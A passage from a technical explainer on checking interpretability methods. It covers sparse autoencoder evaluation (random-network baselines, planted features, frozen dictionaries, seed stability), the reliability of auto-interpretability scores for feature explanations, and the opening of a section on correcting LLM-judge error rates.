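Here *dⱼ* is the direction of latent *j*, *zⱼ* is how strongly the latent is active, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. In the simplest kind of SAE, *f* is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the average of

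‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Each direction *dⱼ* must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking *zⱼ* and lengthening *dⱼ*.

Newer architectures control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does this across a batch of tokens, so only the average number of active latents is fixed, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Researchers usually report the quality of the reconstruction as

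explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where *h̄* is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

The case for reading latents as the model's own features rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction and using only a few at a time. An activation would then be a sum *a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …* in which most of the *a*'s are zero. The SAE's reconstruction has the same form. If it is accurate and uses few latents, each with a readable meaning, this suggests but does not prove that the SAE's directions, the *d*'s, are the model's features, the *f*'s.

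The training loss doesn't guarantee that an SAE's latents match the model's features. Suppose two features point at right angles and are always active together, each with strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with *z* = √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training favours the merged latent. Features that are only sometimes active together also cause problems. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions that a latent for words starting with L may fail to activate on "lion" because a more specific latent for "lion" activates instead.

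### SAEs on random networks

If latents were readable only because they captured something the network had learned, the latents of an SAE trained on a random network should be unreadable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the activations from 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model then wrote an explanation of each latent, and the auto-interpretability score measured how well the model could predict from that explanation where the latent activates.

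They compared the trained network with three random ones and a noise control:

| Network | What is random | Explanation scores | Variety of tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | High | Grows in later layers |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began | Often similar to trained | Low |
| Re-randomised | All weights, redrawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Often similar to trained | Low |
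| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back | Often similar to trained | Low |
| Noise control | The input vectors, redrawn every time a token occurs | Near chance | High throughout |

On the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. Explained variance was also broadly similar. The redrawn networks resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 network did, possibly because redrawing preserves the scale of the trained weights.

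The noise control indicates that the scores depend on each word having a consistent vector. It uses the trained network, but no word has a consistent vector, so the SAE can't form a latent that follows a word. A random network does give each word a consistent vector. An SAE can then have a latent for "because", and anyone who reads the explanation "activates on the word 'because'" can predict its activations almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues show why the sparse structure of text can survive random weights. If the input is *h = Dz*, with most entries of *z* equal to zero, multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *(WD)z*, which has new directions but the same sparse values. In their toy experiments, random nonlinear networks also seemed to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the preserved sparsity or the added sparsity explains the result.

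A different measurement did separate the trained network from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated it most and worked out the share *p_v* of the activation that fell on each token *v*. They then computed the entropy

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

With logarithms to base 2, a latent that activates on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained network, but latents in the random networks still activated on only one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't distinguish the trained network, because the noise control had it too. On average, neither the random networks nor the noise control produced latents that activate on many different tokens and still have an explanation that predicts their activations.

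Other researchers found that explanation scores do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), who saw a clear difference in a one-layer language model. Heap and colleagues' own results are compatible with this, since random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A rare word in a text often stands for a concept by itself, while a knight fork in chess is a relation between several pieces, so the random network is a harder null to beat on text. The same was true for pictures of a single digit.

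An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs capture something extra from trained networks, and they explicitly don't claim that SAEs capture nothing extra.

### Planted features

A known-answer test for an SAE needs activations whose true features the researcher knows. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made such data by drawing 3,200 random directions *fᵢ* in a space of 100 dimensions and summing a few of them for each example:

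x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

*bᵢ* is 1 if feature *i* is active and 0 otherwise, and *cᵢ* is its strength. In one version, every feature was active with probability 0.00625, so 20 were active on average. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.063, because features in real models vary greatly in how often they occur. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Both numbers matched the true values, which nobody knows for a real model.

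When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. When frequencies varied, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

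The failure on rare features comes from how often each feature activates in the test. Korznikov and colleagues spread the activation probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE that ignores the rarer half loses almost nothing in reconstruction. If the features a safety researcher is looking for are also rare in a language model, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the SAE has found them.

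The planted data contain no noise, so the true features would explain nearly all the variance. Someone who knew this would have seen an explained variance of 71% as a warning. On a real model, nobody knows how much variance the true features would explain, so the same figure wouldn't reveal a problem.

These failures may not carry over to language models, because Korznikov and colleagues made the features independent of one another, and real features are not independent. When they ran the same architectures on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Recovery also depends on how hard the task is. In a toy test modelled on earlier work, Heap and colleagues found that an SAE recovered planted features almost perfectly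 if it had enough latents and the sparsity penalty was in the right range.

### Frozen dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues couldn't compare latents with true features in a real language model, so they disabled parts of the SAE's learning and checked whether its scores dropped. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions *dⱼ* stay at random values and only the encoder learns.
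- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay at random values. The SAE learns when a latent is strong enough to count as active, and which direction the latent adds.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and may move, as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

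| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is the latent most closely related to a concept, and chance is 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers move latent values from a text about one city, such as Tokyo, into a text about another, such as Paris. The editing score averages how often the intended fact, such as the country, changes and how often other facts stay the same.

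According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen-decoder baseline, while the 0.87 and 0.73 come from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The fully frozen baselines were much worse at reconstruction, including with JumpReLU, where they explained 0.58 and about 0.60 of the variance, against 0.85 for the trained SAE.

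The gap in causal editing is larger than it looks, because an edit that changed nothing would still score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the rest. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing, and the trained SAE's lead of 0.17 is most of its margin over that baseline. On layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAEs scored only about 0.51, so near-equal scores there mainly show that the test had almost no editing effect to measure.

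The soft-frozen decoder did keep up, but its directions are only partly random. Let *u* be a latent's starting direction and *v* any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

d = 0.8u + 0.6v

The length of *d* is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1 and its cosine with *u* is 0.8, so the move is allowed. Its cosine with *v* is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost any target is nearly at right angles to the start, so each latent can turn a long way towards whatever direction lowers the loss. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given direction exactly is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but almost every latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that direction.

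Their tighter limits show how much a small turn raises the editing score. With fixed, uniformly random directions, the score was 0.56. When each direction could turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95 with its start), the score rose to 0.68, close to the trained SAE's 0.72. At that limit, a latent can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a direction at right angles to its start. So the score does reflect learning, but it barely distinguishes a latent that points along a feature from one that is only tilted towards it.

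The encoder, which both decoder baselines leave free to learn, could also explain the interpretability result. An auto-interpretability score depends on when a latent activates, and the encoder determines that, so a soft-frozen SAE could respond to meaningful patterns in the text whatever its decoder directions were. The frozen encoder is the better null for this score. It did much worse, though about 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7.

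Korznikov and colleagues also report, in an appendix, that the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per condition, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the scores are equal. The experiment does show that an SAE can score respectably on probing and editing without a well-learned dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

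### Training the SAE again

If an SAE found the one true set of features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. Latents have no fixed order across SAEs, so the researchers matched them one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

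On Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. On Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had about 131,000 latents, they shared 30%. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One had the explanation "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and an explanation score of 0.865, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words.

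SAE latents don't behave like random draws from one moderately larger list, as we might expect if the model had more features than one dictionary can hold and each run found a different sample of them. Paulo and Belrose's larger experiment allows a rough test of this. If every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in any other SAE, about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight others in a set of nine. The actual share was about 35%. Some latents recur in almost every run, while many hardly ever do.

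In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied these two groups by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they computed the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a matching direction, defined as one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This match is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

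The unstable latents changed direction from run to run, but together they spanned much the same part of the activation space, so they weren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with planted features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrelated directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. A claim about such a region of activation space may therefore be valid even though a claim about any one latent in it is not.

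They also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although the SAEs could still get high explanation scores. Stability is therefore one of the few measures so far that distinguishes a trained language model from a random one. The evidence comes from a single small model, but it is a reason to trust stable latents more than readable ones.

SAEs with more stable latents reconstruct the model's activations less well. In the same GPT-2 layer, ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Raising *k*, the number of active latents in a TopK SAE, from 32 to 80 improved the reconstruction but increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar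 trade-off when testing whether a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare latents in GPT-2, the probability fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as *k* rose from 32 to 128. Rare latents often only just make it into the top *k*, so a small change in wording can push them out. This is correct for latents that respond to specific wording, as some of them may, but a latent explained in terms of meaning should stay active on a paraphrase.

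The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched their latents to those of an SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of latents on Gemma 2 2B that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
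| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At small budgets, reconstruction and several other benchmark scores were already close to those of the full-size SAE. Explanation scores sometimes fell as the data increased. A researcher who stopped training when the benchmarks levelled off would have had a dictionary largely different from the one more data produces.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the data but not the seed, so these figures don't show how closely two full-size runs would agree. They also prove that a small and a large dataset lead to the same features in the long run, but only under several conditions, including that training finds the best solution and that there is only one, apart from the order of the latents. More data can't make either of these conditions true. The planar features in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment show how the second can fail.

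In one of their examples, two latents from different SAEs had an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, but the explanation for one was about medical topics and the explanation for the other was about mathematical expressions. In another pair, with an average cosine above 0.8, both latents responded to comparatives such as "more than". Cosines in the middle range are therefore poor evidence that two latents represent the same thing.

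### Usefulness and the replies to critics

Many researchers want to use SAEs for practical tasks, such as detecting a concept or steering a model's output. The natural test is to compare the SAE with a simpler method, such as a linear probe on the raw activations, on the same task and examples. Korznikov and colleagues cite several 2025 studies with unfavourable results for SAEs. They cite a case study of sparse probing by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly. They also cite two sources for weak performance on downstream tasks: AxBench, a steering benchmark, and a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team whose title includes the words "deprioritising SAE research".

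A probe learns from labels and an SAE doesn't, so the probe could win such a comparison even if every latent were a genuine feature of the model. A poor result is therefore limited evidence against the latents, though it does remove the argument that they must be real because they work so well. A good result would be equally limited evidence for them, since the frozen baselines also got usable scores.

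One defence of SAEs is that a small group of latents can represent a concept even if no single latent matches it. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, so accepting this defence means giving up the main use of SAEs. They also let a classifier use the five best latents, and found accuracy gaps of only 3.0% to 7.9% between trained SAEs and the best frozen baseline. They treat these gaps as marginal, but when accuracy is high, a small gap can mean a large difference in errors. In the widest gap, the trained SAE reached 90.0% and the baseline 82.9%, so the trained SAE made about 40% fewer errors, which gives the defence some support.

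Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best defence in these studies, though they don't present their work as one. They pooled latents from several runs and kept those that recurred most, which produced SAEs that were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed activations almost as well. Researchers could do this routinely, but they would have to train several SAEs. Paulo and Belrose more modestly recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activation space, without assuming that the model uses the same divisions. That reading is compatible with every result above and is enough for generating hypotheses, but it doesn't justify claiming that a model has no deception feature because none appeared in the SAE. A latent may be missing because the feature is rare, the seed was unlucky or the SAE merged its direction with another.

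### The order of checks

If the latents are only a means to a task, the comparison with a linear probe comes first, and a researcher may need nothing else. For a claim about the model's own features, it makes sense to begin with the checks that need no new training on the model:

1. If the SAE's architecture or training recipe is new, run it on planted features, both with equal frequencies and with widely varying ones. Report the share of features recovered next to the explained variance.
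2. For each latent that the claim relies on, check whether a short list of tokens predicts its activations as well as the written explanation does. If so, describe it as a token latent.
3. Paraphrase the texts that activate the latent. An explanation in terms of meaning is wrong, or at least incomplete, if the latent usually drops out.
4. Train the SAE again with another seed and look for the same latent. If it has no close match, restrict the claim to the subspace around it, and only if that subspace reappears.
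5. Train the same SAE on a copy of the network with random weights, including random embeddings. Compare explanation scores among latents with similar token entropy, so that single-word latents don't dominate the result.
6. If the evidence is a benchmark score, train the frozen baselines too and report each of them separately. For scores that depend on when latents activate, the frozen encoder is the most relevant. In Korznikov and colleagues' set-up, each SAE took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.
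7. Change the latent's value during a run of the model and compare the effect with that of an equally large change along the direction of an unrelated latent. A latent can pass all the other checks and still reflect information that the model never uses.

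## Checking the scores given to written explanations of features

Several of these checks use the auto-interpretability score, which is itself a measurement tool. The score is meant to measure whether a written explanation correctly describes when a latent activates. It doesn't show whether the latent reflects anything the network learned, since Heap and colleagues found high scores on random networks. Even for its intended purpose, how well the score works depends on the test texts and on the formula that turns a language model's answers into a number.

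### From activations to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the method for neurons, which are units of the network itself. Later researchers applied it to SAE latents. The researcher first runs the network on a large body of text and records where the unit activates. A language model, the explainer, then reads the excerpts that activate the unit most and writes a short explanation, such as "words related to American football positions". In a second call, a scorer receives the explanation and some test excerpts without their activations, and predicts the activations.

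In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts a value *âₜ* for every token *t*. The score is the correlation with the true activations *aₜ* over all tokens in the test excerpts:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(âₜ − m) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(âₜ − m)²]

Here *ā* and *m* are the averages of the true and predicted activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and unrelated predictions score about 0.

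Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed two cheaper scores that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer decides whether an excerpt activates the latent at all. In fuzzing, the excerpt arrives with some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Researchers often summarise the answers as

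balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating excerpts answered "yes" + share of non-activating excerpts answered "no")

which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives 0.5.

The three scores can disagree about the same explanation. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, an explanation about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it described the right kind of token but not the sentences in which that token activates the latent. An explanation about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because recognizing that a marked token belongs to a web address is much easier than predicting which part of the address activates the latent.

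The choice of excerpts shown to the explainer also affects the explanation and its score. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the strongest activations of one latent, it described buffers as things that separate or protect. With examples from the whole range of activations, it added "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. A test on the strongest activations alone would probably have missed the difference. But the wider sample isn't always better. For a latent that responds to descriptions of food, the explainer used the wider sample to write a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, while its explanation from the top examples scored 0.89.

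### Removing and adding labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scoring formulas. They represented an explanation as a list of labels, with a 1 for each input it fits and a 0 for the rest. To imitate an explanation that is too narrow, they removed half of the 1s at random from the correct labels. To imitate one that is too broad, they instead added false 1s at random until the number of 1s doubled. The score should fall in both cases. A formula passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every test. The tests covered real neurons from vision and language models, as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

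Five of the 18 formulas passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. IoU divides the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. Precision failed the test with missing labels. Recall, AUC and balanced accuracy failed the test with extra labels.

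Balanced accuracy fails because most latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent activates on 1,000 of a million texts (the figures are invented), and compare a correct explanation with one that fits only half of those texts and one that fits all of them plus 1,000 others:

| Explanation | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too narrow | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
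| Too broad | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The broad explanation is wrong about half of the texts it fits. But those 1,000 mistakes are only about 0.1% of the 999,000 non-activating texts, so specificity is still 99.9%.

In practice, the broad explanation would usually get a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts. If the non-activating excerpts are a random sample, there is only about a 10% chance that they include any of the 1,000 problem texts. Computing F1 on the same 200 excerpts would not help, because the texts that expose the mistake would still be missing.

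A scoring formula that passes a test on all the inputs can fail it on a selected sample of excerpts. Bills and colleagues computed correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs this way, adding false labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of real neurons, compared with more than 99% with all the inputs. They also ran a known-answer test on units such as the output neurons of image classifiers, where the right explanation is the name of the class. They measured how consistently each formula scored right explanations above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation averaged 0.88 on all the inputs and 0.66 on the mixture.

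Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Random extra labels are a simple kind of error, although Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly identical results when they replaced the correct concept with a real broader category. They also used correct labels throughout, so the tests don't cover labelling mistakes made by a language model.

### High-scoring explanations that fail

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked what a high score meant in OpenAI's release. They sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. They also collected sentences that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the explanation.

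The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did activate on one about Philadelphia. The explanations still matched their own neurons far better than random neurons, for which the F1 was 0.

Huang and colleagues explain the gap with an imaginary neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is about 0.5%. A test built from the explanation would include "2001" in about half of its sentences.

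The study makes the explanations look somewhat worse than they are in two ways. It counted any activation above zero, while a high simulation score was meant to show that the explanation covers a neuron's strongest activations. The correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score also comes only from explanations that scored 0.8 or more. Such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so this figure doesn't show that the score is useless for telling good explanations from bad ones in general.

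### Causal tests of explanations

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations describe what the neurons do in the model. They used tasks that depend on a concept, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They ranked the neurons whose explanations mentioned the concept by explanation score, then replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons with those from a run on a different input. If those neurons carry the concept, the model's answer should change to match the other input.

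On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation score changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones, though neurons related to numbers did better than random. Huang and colleagues also chose neurons simply because they activated on the relevant words and few others, and these did much better on every task.

This is good evidence against using explanation scores to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence about any particular explanation, because the ranked sets were not limited to explanations scoring 0.8 or more. Huang and colleagues also found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so even a perfect explanation of one neuron would have failed this test. Single neurons may be too small a unit for it.

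Paulo and colleagues turned the causal question into a score of its own. They strengthen a latent while the model writes, have a language model explain the effect on the text, and compute

S = average of [log p(z | text written with the change) − log p(z | text written without it)]

where *z* is the explanation and *p* is the probability that a scorer model gives it after reading the text. The score is high if the changed text makes the explanation more likely. Comparisons have to hold the strength of the change fixed, since a strong enough change makes the model produce nearly the same output every time, which is trivially easy to explain.

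One latent in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words associated with reputation, though the explanation of its inputs had a detection score of only 0.6. Across latents, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. A low fuzzing or detection score is therefore a poor reason to discard a latent that might affect the output, and a high score doesn't support a claim about the latent's effect on the output.

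### Scoring without the explanation

A surface baseline for these scores is a rule that does not use the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) ran such rules on test excerpts from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of latents and their scores. The main sample was 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 random latents from GPT-2 small.

Neuronpedia's pipeline cut each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak was on the ninth token, at the centre. Fuzzing marks the strongly activating tokens, so the centre token in these excerpts was almost always marked. In the non-activating excerpts, the code placed the marks at fixed positions that almost never included the centre. The rule "yes if the centre token is marked" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that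 produced the stored scores.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had been used. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts were at random positions instead, the centre rule would score 0.880 and no longer be clearly better than the language models (p = 0.16). A score of 0.880 is about what we should expect, because these excerpts had 3.6 marks on average. Random placement would therefore mark the centre of a 17-token excerpt about 21% of the time and reduce the rule's specificity to about 79%.

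A second rule uses only the number of marks in each excerpt and doesn't depend on the positions. Activating excerpts had only 1.9 marks on average, so the count reveals which excerpts are activating. This rule reached 0.969, which makes it the stronger evidence that the excerpts contain a shortcut.

The language models showed no sign of using the centre shortcut. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 excerpts where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating excerpts and rejected all 5 non-activating ones, though this is a small sample. It is still unclear whether the scorers used the mark count. They were more accurate on latents where the count rule was more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but this could also be because some latents have clearer patterns than others.

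The shortcut is a bigger problem for a scorer trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored excerpts to predict which tokens activate a latent, given the latent's explanation. It reached a correlation of 0.526 on new latents. The same model trained without explanations reached 0.438, which is 83% as high.

For simulation scores, Chen tested whether shortcuts like these change which latents look best explained. Chen scored 49 latents both on the stored excerpts and on ordinary text cut at random positions, where the peak can be anywhere. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, and by criteria fixed in advance, the test did not show that the shortcut had reordered the latents. But when Chen tried the test on artificial rankings, it detected a problem only once the shortcut's weight reached about 60%, so it could have missed a moderate reordering.

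The ranking test used a single scorer, TypeSafe AI's commercial model Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The study is a preprint by one author, who lists Dimension Gate as an affiliation and gives a New York University email address. The paper declares no affiliation with TypeSafe AI and no funding from it, and this declaration is the only evidence on the point. A connection to the company would matter little for the two fuzzing rules, which involve only stored data from other language models. It would matter more for the ranking test and the paper's finding that Jev did better than GPT-4's published simulations.

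Removing one shortcut can leave another. The current version of delphi, an open-source pipeline, no longer centres the excerpts by default, but it marks the same position in every non-activating excerpt. On excerpts that Chen built with this code, a rule based on that position scored 0.978. Ten of the 50 activating test excerpts for each latent had also been shown to the explainer, so each explanation was tested partly on excerpts it was written from.

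### What to report beside the score

A score of 0.84 could come from the explanation, the way the excerpts were built, or both. The first comparison to report is how the same scorer does on the same excerpts when the explanations are shuffled among latents. The excerpts don't change, so any drop has to come from the explanations. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median detection score was 0.74 with real explanations and 0.51 with random ones.

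The second comparison is with the best-scoring rule that doesn't use the explanation, applied to the same excerpts. Researchers should choose the candidate rules in advance. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the best rule's score and shuffling lowers it to that rule's score or below.

That standard is stricter than some claims need. Suppose the score is 0.84 with real explanations and 0.52 with shuffled ones, while the best explanation-free rule reaches 0.98. The drop of 0.32 shows that the scorer used the explanations. But it may have used them only to recognise the topic and relied on the marks for the rest, so 0.84 can't be taken as a measure of how precisely the explanations describe the latents. The shuffled comparison is enough to show that explanations help the scorer, but a claim about their quality needs excerpts on which the explanation-free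 rules fail.

For rules that use only the marks, the best possible result is

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + D)

where *D* measures how much the patterns of marks differ between activating and non-activating excerpts, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. Giving each non-activating excerpt the marks of a randomly chosen activating one makes *D* zero in expectation, so such a rule can do no better than 0.5 on average. Chen derived this remedy but did not test it. The remedy for simulation, cutting ordinary text at random positions, did work. The best position rule shared by all latents then had a correlation of 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, scored 0.194 and 0.019.

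Neither comparison detects an explanation that is too broad. For a latent that activates only on tennis, "words about sport" would still score much higher than a shuffled explanation. The non-activating excerpts therefore need to include near misses, such as texts about football. Paulo and colleagues suggest using latents with similar decoder directions to find them.

Scoring also needs to be repeated with a new draw of excerpts. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs on two language models in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. The reliability of detection scores was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B, and that of simulation scores was about zero on both. Average scores changed little between draws, but the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing scores were more reliable across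 draws, at 0.35 and 0.16, but their reliability was only about 0.25 when just the wording of the explanations changed.

Averaging over several draws can help. If the errors are independent and one draw has reliability *ρ*, the average of *k* draws has reliability

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With *ρ* = 0.18, five draws give about 0.52, just above the minimum of 0.5 that van der Ben and colleagues recommend. With *ρ* = 0.07, reaching that minimum takes 14 draws. If *ρ* is zero, as it roughly was for simulation, no number of draws will make the scores good enough to pick out individual latents.

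## Checking an LLM judge and correcting its scores

Researchers also use language models as judges of a model's behaviour. In a steering experiment, they add a direction to the model's activations, generate a few thousand answers and have a judge classify each one as a refusal or not. A judge may also label which answers are deceptive to create training data for a probe. Other judges sort the transcripts of reasoning models, for example by whether the written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. The result is usually a rate or a difference between two rates, which depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the model's behaviour.

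Suppose a share *θ* of the answers really are refusals, and the judge has a sensitivity of *q₁* and a specificity of *q₀*. The share of answers that it calls refusals is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term is the real refusals that the judge recognises, and the second is the other answers that it mistakes for refusals. If *q₁* and *q₀* are the same in two conditions, A and B, subtracting one equation from the other gives

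p_A − p_B = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)(θ_A − θ_B)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would measure a true difference of 10 percentage points as 6, which is too small but has the right sign.

Steering can break the assumption behind this result, because it may change the style of the text as well as its content. If strong steering makes a model's text repetitive, the judge may make different mistakes on it, and that difference then looks like an effect of the steering.

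### The procedure

1. Write a rubric that says what counts as a positive case and how to treat borderline ones. Fix the rubric, the judge's version and its settings before looking at any results.
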